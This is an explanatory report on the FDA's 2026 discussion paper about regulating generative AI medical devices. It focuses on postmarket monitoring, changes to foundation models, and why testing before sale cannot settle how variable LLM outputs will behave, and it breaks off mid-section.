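# What the FDA asked in 2026 about monitoring generative AI medical devices after they go on sale

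## What is the FDA consulting on, and how does it regulate medical devices?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States, and it oversees those devices once they are in use. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The agency accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

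Part of the paper concerns postmarket monitoring, meaning planned and repeated checks on how a device performs after it goes on sale. Unlike most device software, a generative AI device may give different outputs for the same input, and it may change without its maker changing it. Whatever the FDA decides about such devices would add to the rules that already govern every device before and after sale.

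### When software is a medical device

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, and if it does not do so mainly through chemical action or metabolism, as a drug does. Software alone can meet this definition. The FDA writes in its discussion paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions. A language model that drafts appointment reminders is therefore outside the FDA's device rules, but the same model becomes part of a device when a company sells it to interpret chest X-rays.

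Congress also excluded some software functions from the definition in section 520(o) of the Act, including administrative tools, general wellness products and some clinical decision support. Clinical decision support is software that offers recommendations about a patient's care. It is excluded only if it addresses a health care professional rather than a patient, and the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Gary Weissman, who studies the regulation of clinical AI at the University of Pennsylvania, said in STAT's *FDA Announces Sweeping Changes to Oversight of Wearables, AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) that it was "unclear how generative AI systems fit into this framework".

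The discussion paper does not change which functions count as medical devices. The law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes the FDA's acknowledgment that some or all of the generative AI functions now spreading in health care may fall outside its device oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's comment letter, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asks the agency to settle whether a function is a device before applying any new risk framework to it. The order also matters for monitoring, because the FDA does not require makers to monitor products that are not devices.

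### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and the class largely determines how a device reaches the market. Many low-risk devices need no review.

The most common route for devices that need review is the 510(k), named after a section of the Act. The maker argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, which regulators call the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker can often show this with laboratory and software tests alone. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device.

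A device with no predicate falls into Class III by default, even if its risks are low. The De Novo route lets the maker ask the FDA to place the new type of device in Class I or II instead. If the agency agrees, it creates a new classification, usually with special controls such as specified tests or labeling. Later devices of the same type can then cite the first one as their predicate in a 510(k).

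Class III devices go through premarket approval. The maker has to show a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness with evidence about its own device, usually from clinical trials, and cannot rely on an earlier product. The term "authorization" covers the outcomes of all three routes.

### What a device maker owes after sale

Authorization also starts postmarket duties. Those in the FDA's letter clearing UpDoc, an insulin-management app, are typical. The FDA (2025) reminds the company that it must register and list the device, label it truthfully, report related adverse events, and run a quality system, meaning internal procedures for controlling design, handling defects and documenting changes. The company must file a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to the device's intended use, or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The exception is changes the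 FDA agreed to beforehand in a predetermined change control plan, a document listing the modifications a maker may make without a new submission.

Nothing on that list requires the company to recheck on a schedule whether the device still performs as it did when the FDA cleared it. The agency can order a surveillance study for certain Class II and III devices, or make one a condition of premarket approval, but it decides case by case. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, wrote in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the quality system rules leave this gap because a design change is what triggers new verification after release, and a generative AI device's performance may drift without any discrete change.

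### Generative AI devices and foundation models

Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's definition of generative AI, which covers models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce "derived synthetic content", whether text, images, audio or video. In this report, a generative AI device is a medical device in which generative AI is integral to the output or function. Many such devices run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that often comes from another company. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that these outside developers vary in how much they disclose about their training data, design and testing.

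Suppose a company sells a chatbot that adjusts insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. A patient types that her glucose before breakfast has been 180 for three mornings, above her target range of 80 to 130, and asks what to do. The chatbot answers with a new dose. To build it, the company licensed a foundation model and added instructions (a prompt), a way to look up dosing guidelines, and filters that block certain replies. If the model itself works out the dose, generative AI is integral to the output, so the chatbot is a generative AI device. Another patient might put the same facts in different words and get a different answer. The foundation model's supplier might also update the model without any decision by the device maker.

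In the discussion paper, the FDA focuses on evaluating the assembled product, set up as patients and clinicians will use it. Eglovitch quotes the agency's phrase for this, "the final user-facing device". A good score for the foundation model alone would be weak evidence of what the insulin chatbot says to a patient, because the prompt, the look-up and the filters also shape the reply. This focus on the whole product also means that the device maker remains responsible, even where another company built the most important component.

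### The discussion paper

The Digital Health Center of Excellence wrote the paper. It is a unit within the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, the part of the agency that regulates devices. The paper runs to 30 pages and, by Lenz's breakdown, puts 26 numbered questions under five subjects:

- how to assess the risk of a generative AI device
- how to evaluate one before sale
- how to monitor one after sale, including whether closer monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand
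- whether developers of foundation models should be able to file confidential information with the FDA, voluntarily, for device makers to cite in their own submissions
- what to do about agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks of several steps with little human involvement

On the page accompanying the discussion paper, the FDA says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, does not propose a change of policy, and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect in future submissions. Guidance does not bind companies, though in practice they tend to follow it, and a discussion paper carries less weight than guidance.

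The agency also declines to say whether it already has the legal power to do what it describes. Lenz thinks the ideas about design and premarket testing fit existing processes, but the postmarket controls may need new authority. If she is right, monitoring is the part of the paper most likely to need action from Congress.

The generative AI paper follows two meetings of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, in November 2024 and November 2025, but formal policy may not come soon. Covington compares the paper with the FDA's handling of AI devices in general. The FDA published a discussion paper on those in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came only years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy through individual decisions. It authorized the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress gave it express authority to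 do so. A device maker with a generative AI product ready in 2027 may well learn what the FDA wants by negotiating over that product.

### How the FDA might grade risk

The amount of testing and monitoring would depend on risk, which the FDA suggests grading on two axes combined. The first is how independently the software function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels: information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a risk score for a future heart attack or stroke; information that directs an action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care; action under a clinician's supervision; and fully autonomous action. The second axis is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat therefore ranks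 below autonomously starting the orders for clot-dissolving drugs in a stroke. According to Innolitics, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting basal (long-acting) insulin ranks high, although both are only information.

Several considerations complicate placing a device on the grid. The FDA regards directiveness as a continuum, and it would not treat an output as less directive just because it ends with "talk to your doctor." A conversation can begin as general information and end as an instruction, so the agency is considering evaluating conversational devices over whole, realistic conversations. It is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The agency would count sending too many people to the emergency department as a failure, as well as sending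 too few.

Lenz likens the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk. The comparison is loose, because a device's independence affects how likely a person is to catch its errors, not how often it makes them. The Chamber of Commerce supports the general idea but objects that neither manufacturers nor FDA reviewers would have a consistent basis for placing a device on the grid. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that sharp lines would tempt companies to design around them. Covington points to a more basic gap, that the FDA does not explain how the grid relates to Classes I to III or what scrutiny each region would attract. The Chamber argues that the grid cannot determine a device's class, predicate or route, because existing law already governs those. That seems right under the current statute,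 and it would leave the grid as a guide to how much evidence and monitoring to expect.

### How the FDA might test devices before sale

For premarket evaluation, the FDA borrows from the way medicine assesses doctors, who sit examinations and then practice under supervision. Benchmarking, the equivalent of the examination, runs the finished device through large sets of test cases, without patients, to check its clinical knowledge, safety behavior and consistency, among other things. Clinical confirmation then tests whether the device works under real or realistic conditions. The maker might run it on past patients' data, or in a live clinic with its outputs hidden from the people giving care (shadow deployment). The maker might also have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge how the device handles real cases, or conduct a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial. The FDA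 says confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". Lenz observes that the two steps amount to what device engineers already call verification and validation, and doubts that new names will help. When the device is later monitored, the premarket scores would supply the baseline for comparison.

### What is already on the market

Accounts conflict on whether any generative AI device is on sale. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, wrote in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In a statement it reported, Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, wrote that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but had not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled one. A month earlier, Innolitics had cited UpDoc as proof that a narrow, clinician-supervised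 language-model function could pass 510(k) review.

The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc (K253281) as a drug dose calculator that the agency found substantially equivalent on 23 December 2025. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc as a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician enters the treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting doses and the glucose targets. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by hand or by talking or typing to a component called the Conversation Service, or UpDoc Agent. The app then computes the next insulin instruction from the clinician's parameters. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

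These documents don't mention a language model or use the term "generative AI". The predicate is d-Nav, an earlier insulin dose calculator into which patients typed their data, and the company lists UpDoc's voice and chat interfaces among the key differences between the two. The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and its usability, but ran no clinical study for the submission. The FDA also authorized a predetermined change control plan, under which every modification must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", so that the same inputs always yield the same dose. The plan's categories of change don't mention replacing a language model.

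On 25 June 2026, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced what it called the first FDA-cleared software device to use patient-facing large language models. The consultancy Innolitics wrote that day, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), that it could not tell whether UpDoc meant K253281 or a newer clearance. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, later linked the announcement to the December decision. Both describe the same design, in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose.

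On that reading the two accounts are compatible, because the FDA cleared a dose calculator with a conversational way of entering data, and the dose does not come from generative AI. This is probably why the department does not count UpDoc, though MedTech Dive did not report a reason. If the company's account is accurate, MedTech Dive's sentence goes too far, because the conversational component is part of a cleared device. That component can also cause harm. If a patient says "one-eighty" and the model records 118, the algorithm will calculate the dose from the wrong number. Innolitics likewise places the main risk in whether the model extracts and routes the right facts.

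UpDoc is also a useful check on the two-axis grid. The FDA lists insulin adjustment as an example of advice with serious consequences, yet it cleared UpDoc as a Class II device by comparison with a predicate, without a clinical study. The fixed dosing rules and the clinician's plan made that possible. The maker of the chatbot in the earlier example could not use the same argument, because the chatbot's model works out the dose itself.

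The FDA has given breakthrough designation to several generative AI tools. This status speeds up the agency's work with a company but does not permit the company to sell the product. The tools include features from Aidoc and from a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft radiology reports. In late November 2026, another developer of report-drafting software announced the same status in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). In 2024, the diabetes company Dexcom added wellness recommendations made by generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors, and said that this needed no premarket submission. The FDA has also admitted generative AI products to its TEMPO pilot, according to MedTech Dive. Companies in the pilot are exempt from premarket authorization requirements and can collect real-world data while patients use their products.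 One of them, Limbic, delivers cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

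## What does the FDA ask about monitoring, and what had it already been told?

Section VI of the discussion paper covers devices already on sale, and its questions appear to be numbers 18 to 24. Innolitics identifies four of them by number: 18 is about accepting more uncertainty before sale, 20 is about using software to supervise a device, 22 is about which changes a maker can handle internally, and 24 is about changes to another company's foundation model. Law firms describe other parts of the section without giving question numbers, including a question about who should do the monitoring.

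The FDA had heard about most of these subjects before. Its advisers spent a day on monitoring in November 2024, and in September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. The main difference in 2026 is that the agency connects monitoring to its decisions about whether to authorize a device and whether to review changes to it.

### Question 18: more uncertainty before sale

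The FDA says on page 19, as Innolitics quotes it, that it is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks "through greater reliance on postmarket monitoring". Every authorization involves some uncertainty, because tests cover only some of the patients and situations a device will encounter. The FDA is asking how much uncertainty to accept when a device goes on sale if its maker commits to monitoring it afterward.

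The maker of the insulin chatbot that works out doses itself might show that the chatbot recommends safe doses in thousands of simulated conversations, but have little evidence about patients who also have kidney disease, in whom insulin can act for longer. The FDA could ask for a clinical study of these patients before authorizing the chatbot. Or it could authorize the chatbot sooner and rely on the maker to review these patients' conversations and act on any dangerous advice. Patients would then get it earlier, but some with kidney disease would use it before anyone knew how well it worked for people like them.

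The law firm alert *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes an idea that would let makers of certain devices, in some circumstances, do some of the work of showing safety and effectiveness after sale. In return, they would offer monitoring, re-evaluation and change control. Covington does not think the FDA intends a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. On that reading, makers would still have to meet the usual standard of safety and effectiveness.

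The FDA has not said which devices might qualify. It suggests scaling monitoring to risk, but this does not identify them, because high-risk devices most need monitoring and also give the agency the most reason to want firm evidence first. It is therefore unclear whether the insulin chatbot would qualify.

The trade is not new; in 2015 the agency issued guidance on when makers of devices that need premarket approval could collect some of their data after sale. It is less clear that the agency could enforce a similar promise after a 510(k) clearance, because it has limited power to order surveillance studies.

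Innolitics considers question 18 the most important in the paper, and tells companies that plan to answer only one question to choose it. Its reason is largely financial, since the answer decides whether a company pays for most of its evidence before or after it has revenue. Innolitics builds testing systems for device makers, so it would also gain if more of the evidence were collected after sales begin. The question matters to patients because they would then bear more of the risk while that evidence was still coming in.

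### What monitoring might consist of

Crowell & Moring list three components that the FDA puts forward as possible parts of a monitoring program:

- periodic re-benchmarking, in which the maker runs the device through its premarket tests again and compares the scores with thresholds fixed in advance
- periodic clinician review, in which independent clinicians grade a sample of the device's real inputs and outputs
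- monitoring for drift, meaning a fall in performance because the patients, the data or parts of the underlying model have changed

For the insulin chatbot, the maker might rerun the original test conversations every three months, pay diabetes specialists to read a few hundred real ones, and watch for a shift in users' ages or in the average dose the chatbot recommends. These checks would catch different problems. If the chatbot's model changed, the next rerun might reveal it, but someone would have to look at real conversations to find problems with a kind of patient the maker never included in the test set.

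Much depends on details the FDA leaves open, such as how often to run the tests and how many conversations to sample. Fixing the thresholds in advance is an important part of the idea, because otherwise a maker could see a lower score and then decide that the decline was acceptable.

### Question 20: software that supervises software

The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. These would be AI systems that read a device's inputs and outputs and flag or score what looks wrong. Their advantage is that they could read all of a popular chatbot's conversations, while clinicians could read only a small sample.

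According to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a post by the law firm Hall Render, the FDA recognizes that someone would also need to evaluate the supervisory tools. The agency would then have to decide whether to accept an automated grader's scores as evidence that a device remains safe, or to use them only to choose which conversations a clinician should read. Monitoring would cost much less under the first policy, but an error in the grader would do much more damage.

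In its discussion of premarket testing, the FDA suggests that the experts who grade a device's answers should be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the model. It adds that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (large language model). Innolitics takes this to mean that a language model may grade answers if it is independent and qualified. If the FDA applied the same principle to monitoring, a maker could have difficulty using the foundation model inside its device to check that device's work.

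### Who should do the monitoring

The FDA asks how device makers and others should divide responsibility for monitoring. According to Arnold & Porter, the others include clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies. Digital Health Insights' list of the FDA's main questions adds independent evaluators and includes a question about AI agents.

The question is hard partly because no single party has all the information. The maker of the insulin chatbot has the conversations and knows which version of the software produced them, but it would not normally know that a patient went to an emergency department that night with dangerously low glucose. The hospital knows about the visit but may not know that a chatbot recommended the dose. If the FDA left all monitoring to makers, they would still need a way to learn about outcomes.

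The answer would also affect what the agency can enforce, because its device rules apply mainly to manufacturers. Hospitals have some duties to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices, but the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine and has no general power to make a professional society review transcripts. A plan that gave hospitals or professional societies a large role would depend on their agreement, or on contracts with the manufacturer.

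### Question 22: which changes the FDA should see first

A generative AI device can change in more ways than most software. The maker may update or retrain it on purpose, the model may evolve in use, or the company that supplies the foundation model may alter that model. Hall Render also lists parts outside the model that can change, including the prompt, the method for looking up information and the filters.

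In Question 22, the FDA asks which of these changes a maker could handle within its own quality system. Arnold & Porter describe a range of options, from documenting a change internally and proceeding with it to getting the FDA's authorization first. A predetermined change control plan falls between these two.

A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness already needs a new 510(k), but it can be hard to tell which changes could. Suppose the maker of the insulin chatbot adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to use simpler words. The same model writes the explanation and works out the dose, so the new instruction might alter both. In ordinary software, changing the wording on a screen would rarely affect a dose calculation elsewhere in the program.

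The FDA suggests that the assessment a device passes before sale could serve as a baseline, and that the maker could test the device again "against the same capabilities" after a change. A maker that already re-benchmarks its device periodically as part of monitoring could use the same system to test a change such as a new prompt. The results would give both the maker and the FDA firmer evidence than the maker's opinion that the change was minor.

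A predetermined plan has to list changes in advance, which limits its use for generative AI because the technology's changes are hard to foresee. Hall Render describes this tension and reports that the FDA acknowledges the difficulty. For example, a maker can plan to add new dosing guidelines every year but cannot easily describe a foundation model that its supplier has not yet built. Crowell & Moring advises companies to start on these plans while designing the product, since the initial FDA submission has to include them.

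The agency has to weigh two risks when deciding which prompt edits to review. If it asked to see every edit, a maker that found its chatbot giving dangerous advice might have to wait before correcting it. But if it left all such edits to makers, a series of seemingly small changes could make the product very different from the one the FDA assessed.

### Question 24: changes by the foundation model's supplier

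Arnold & Porter reports that in Question 24 the FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to a third-party foundation model that may affect safety or effectiveness. Covington adds that the agency mentions contractual arrangements and technical controls as safeguards.

A contract could require the supplier to give notice before it changes the model. Technical controls could include pinning, which fixes the device to one version of the model, or regularly rerunning the same test cases to see whether the answers have changed. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate pinning and notice now, without waiting for the FDA. Neither gives complete protection, because the supplier may eventually withdraw the pinned version, and the maker would then have to switch to a new model even if it hadn't finished testing it.

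If a supplier alters a model without notice, the device maker may never start its procedures for reviewing a design change. The FDA could expect makers to use only suppliers that promise to tell them about changes, or to test often enough to detect changes themselves. Small device makers may have little bargaining power over a large AI company, so the first approach could limit which models they can use.

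### What the advisory committee said in 2024

The Digital Health Advisory Committee is a group of outside experts whose advice does not bind the FDA. Its first meeting, in November 2024, was about generative AI devices. The members discussed premarket evaluation and risk management on the first day and, according to the FDA's summary, the particular problems of monitoring after sale on the second, 21 November. The FDA's transcript shows that the agency gave a presentation in that session on managing changes to such devices, so it was already treating monitoring and change management together.

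According to RAPS, committee chair Ami Bhatt told members that the FDA had set up monitoring for drugs and devices before, "but generative AI is different". She said the task was to work out what infrastructure would be needed to monitor it.

The committee's advice included periodic review of chat transcripts, a way for users to report errors to the maker, and a central database of errors. Transcript review, which is close to what the FDA now calls clinician review, can find mistakes that the user did not notice. Error reports take less work, but someone has to recognize the error first. A patient who receives a plausible but wrong insulin dose has no reason to report it, and if her glucose falls too low, she may blame a missed meal.

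Many devices may run on the same foundation model, and the central database would help reveal errors they share. If the model misreads a particular drug name, each maker might see two or three odd cases and dismiss them, while anyone who could see all the reports together would notice a pattern. None of the three monitoring components in the 2026 paper would reveal that pattern, since each concerns one device at a time.

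In a five-minute public comment to the committee on 21 November, a speaker from the consultancy Innolitics also proposed much of what question 18 now raises. By the consultancy's account, he suggested that an AI model generate artificial test cases resembling the patients at each site using a device. Software would establish the correct answers and compare them with the device's outputs every night. He argued that this would catch drift quickly, so the FDA could accept less evidence before sale.

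A month earlier, Innolitics had published a pre-submission, a set of written questions that a company sends to the FDA before applying to sell a device. One question was whether nightly tests would be enough to detect a cloud supplier changing a model without notice, which is the problem in question 24. Another was whether a language model other than the one in the device could grade test results. Engineers and radiologists would audit the grader's work against acceptance rates above 95 percent, and a second model would also check it.

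Innolitics presents this history as evidence that it anticipated the FDA's thinking. The ideas do overlap, and the FDA cites the 2024 meeting as the origin of its paper. The agency had therefore heard a fairly specific version of the trade almost two years before it asked everyone else about it. But this doesn't establish that the ideas came from this speaker, since a regulator looking at hosted models and variable outputs could easily have arrived at them on its own.

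### The 2025 meeting on mental health devices

The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA asked it to consider a hypothetical prescription device that would use a large language model to provide therapy to adults with major depressive disorder. The members then considered variations, such as a version sold without a prescription and one for children.

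The example is difficult for every monitoring method in the 2026 paper. Therapy takes place over weeks, so a harmful pattern may not show in any single reply, and a reviewer who samples isolated exchanges could miss it. The patient may also be the only person who sees the conversation. Having reviewers read more of it would improve monitoring, but more strangers would then see some of the most private things a patient says.

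### The September 2025 request for comment

On 30 September 2025, between the two committee meetings, the FDA opened a public docket on measuring how AI devices perform in the real world (FDA-2025-N-4203), with comments due by 1 December. The docket covered AI devices in general, including generative ones, according to Mondaq. Ross Law (2025) reported in Medical Device Network that the FDA asked because companies mostly evaluate these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks. Those tests can establish a baseline, but they aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change.

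The FDA asked people to share practical experience. Mondaq's summary and the law firm alert Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* together show six groups of questions:

- **Metrics.** Which measures of safety, effectiveness and reliability do people use, and over what period?
- **Methods and infrastructure.** How do they monitor a device once it is in use, and what part does review by human experts play?
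- **Data.** Where do the data come from, how complete are they, can different systems exchange them, and do they include clinical outcomes and feedback from users?
- **Triggers.** What should prompt a closer look at a device?
- **Use.** How do people interact with the device?
- **Good practice.** What works for validating devices and protecting patients' privacy?

Triggers and data would matter even to a maker that had chosen good metrics. Suppose reviewers judge 2 percent of the insulin chatbot's replies unsafe in one month and 3 percent in the next. The maker needs to know whether the increase is due to chance or the chatbot has become less safe, and at what rate of unsafe replies it should suspend the product. Without outcome data, it also cannot tell whether the unsafe replies hurt anyone.

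### How hospitals and industry replied in 2025

The American Hospital Association submitted *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) on the last day for comments, on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations. Ashley Thompson, a senior vice president, wrote that the potential for "bias, hallucinations and model drift" showed the need for evaluation after deployment. She said that hospitals still use AI mostly for administrative work but are adopting AI medical devices too. MedTech Dive found that the hospitals and medical groups that commented also wanted monitoring after sale, and wanted manufacturers to do it. They said many hospitals lack the resources to evaluate or monitor these tools themselves.

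The association urged the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to fit any new requirements into existing rules, the trade magazine 24x7 reported. It also wanted the agency to address the shortages of infrastructure and resources that hinder monitoring. Its other requests included monitoring plans from manufacturers and changes to how the FDA collects reports of harm.

The hospitals' argument about capacity has merit, even though they have an interest in leaving the cost to manufacturers. A large teaching hospital may employ people who can test a language model, but a small rural hospital probably does not. If monitoring relied on hospitals, the FDA would learn least about the places with the fewest specialists to catch a device's mistakes.

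The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents technology companies, wrote to the FDA about generative AI in November 2025. It agreed that the present position is unclear, and said few established protocols determine who should monitor these tools after deployment, or how. It asked for risk-based guidance specific to generative AI, but warned against "burdensome regulatory mandates". It said partnerships between the agency, developers and health care organizations could work out how oversight should operate.

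Both associations wanted the amount of monitoring to depend on risk, and neither thought current arrangements settled who does what. The hospitals named the party that should do the work, but the technology companies proposed a forum in which the parties would decide. A forum could produce workable methods, but it would leave open who bears the cost in the meantime.

### What the 2026 questions add

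In 2025 the FDA was collecting monitoring methods, so respondents could describe how they monitored a device without taking a view on how much evidence it should need before sale. Question 18 ties monitoring to that evidence. A company that says its monitoring is good enough to catch serious errors is now also arguing for selling its product with less prior testing, which gives the FDA a reason to examine the claim more skeptically.

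The 2026 discussion paper is also more specific about the technology. In 2025 the FDA asked about the role of human experts in monitoring, and it now asks whether an AI supervisor could take over part of the work. The FDA was already concerned in 2025 about performance changing over time. It now adds changes caused by another company, and asks which changes it should authorize in advance. The agency has also taken up the dispute over responsibility that hospitals raised in their replies, and put it to a wider group.

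In their accounts of Section VI, Innolitics, Arnold & Porter, Crowell & Moring and Hall Render mention no question like the one in 2025 about where outcome data would come from and whether different systems could exchange them. Yet question 18 makes that subject more important. If the FDA authorized the insulin chatbot with little evidence about patients with kidney disease, the maker would need to find out what happened to those patients. Much of that information would be in hospital records, and many hospitals say they lack the resources for this kind of work.

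## Why can testing before sale not settle how a generative AI device will behave?

In Question 18, the FDA assumes that some uncertainty about a generative AI device will remain after its maker has tested it. More testing can reduce that uncertainty only so far, because people can type almost anything into these devices and the same question may get different answers. Conversations also change as they go on, and real users differ from the people in the test set. A maker can do more about some of these problems than others.

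### Too many possible inputs

An ordinary insulin calculator accepts a few numbers, each within a known range, so its maker can test the extremes and a good selection of the values in between. The insulin chatbot accepts any sentence, so a patient may mention a steroid injection, a skipped lunch, a religious fast or a glucose reading in the wrong units, in any combination. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisory committee, notes that a chatbot may have to work from "a unique combination of inputs" that its developers never encountered.

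Evaluators of medical software have traditionally tested a large, representative sample of inputs and outputs. In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA writes that the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted by Eglovitch).

A maker can still test a sample, and a short calculation shows how much a clean result proves. Suppose the device fails in a fraction p of real uses, and the maker tests n cases drawn at random from those uses. The chance that every case passes is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

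(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a device handles 300 test cases without a failure, the maker can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 100. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the maker needs about 3,000 cases without a failure.

If patients consult the insulin chatbot 100,000 times a month, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 still means 100 failures a month. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 clean cases can't show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a month, the maker would need about 300,000 clean cases, and a qualified person would have to judge the answers.

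A single failure among the 3,000 cases raises the bound to about 1 in 630. The bound is also higher for smaller groups of patients. If 5 percent of the test cases concern patients with kidney disease, the maker has only 150 such cases, and even if the device handles all of them correctly, a failure rate of 1 in 50 remains possible for that group.

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble real use. Neither assumption is likely to hold fully, because the maker has to assemble the cases before anyone has used the product, and ten versions of one case provide less information than ten different cases. Lenz expects sample sizes and statistical analysis to be the main difficulty with the FDA's ideas for clinical confirmation, and notes that the agency has asked for advice on endpoints and sample sizes.

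### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores to probabilities and draws the next token at random. The usual formula, which Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, set out, is:

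probability of token v = exp(z_v / T) ÷ the sum of exp(z_u / T) over all tokens u

Here z is a token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose the chatbot has written "increase your dose by", the token "2" scores one point higher than "4", and all other tokens score far lower. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "2" about 73 percent of the time and "4" about 27 percent. At 0.5, the split is 88 to 12. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Since each token affects the ones after it, a different choice early in a reply can lead to different advice.

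The FDA observed in 2024 that makers may intend a generative AI product to give different outputs for the same input, whereas engineers generally consider earlier, non-generative AI models reproducible.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but does not guarantee identical answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.3 to the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. AI servers save money by processing several customers' requests together in a batch, and according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the order of additions depends partly on the shape of the batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens scores higher when their scores are almost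 equal.

This variation does not require a random number generator in the hardware. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may give exactly the same result every time for a given batch, but a customer cannot choose which batch a request goes into.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one prompt on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using greedy decoding. The prompt ran alone and then in four different batches. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output differed from the original starting at the 58th token. In the other batches, of 32 and 128 requests, it matched. This shows that batching can change an answer, but a single prompt can't establish how often that happens. For the insulin chatbot, how busy the server is could occasionally affect what a patient reads.

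### What a single run of a test can hide

Suppose the chatbot handles a particular case correctly 90 percent of the time. It will probably pass a test that runs the case once. But if five patients send the same message and the runs are independent, there is a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9^5) that at least one of them gets a wrong answer.

An average score does not show whether a device answers consistently when it is given the same case again. If one device has a 90 percent chance of answering each case correctly, and another always gets the same 90 percent of cases right and the rest wrong, both would score about 90 percent on a single run of a large test. Over five runs, the first would answer only 59 percent of the cases correctly every time, while the second would still answer 90 percent correctly every time. The second device is also easier to repair, because its maker can find and reproduce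 the failures.

Makers would therefore have to decide what counts as passing. They might accept four good answers out of five when the chatbot explains what insulin does, but are unlikely to when it recommends a dose. Lenz objects that the discussion paper acknowledges that outputs vary but does not discuss how makers should set the design requirements from which acceptance criteria are supposed to come.

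### How much medical answers vary between runs

FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, as Shyr and colleagues quote it, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is the agreement between measurements taken under the same conditions, while reproducibility is the agreement under different conditions that the tester specifies beforehand. Several research groups have measured repeatability with medical questions.

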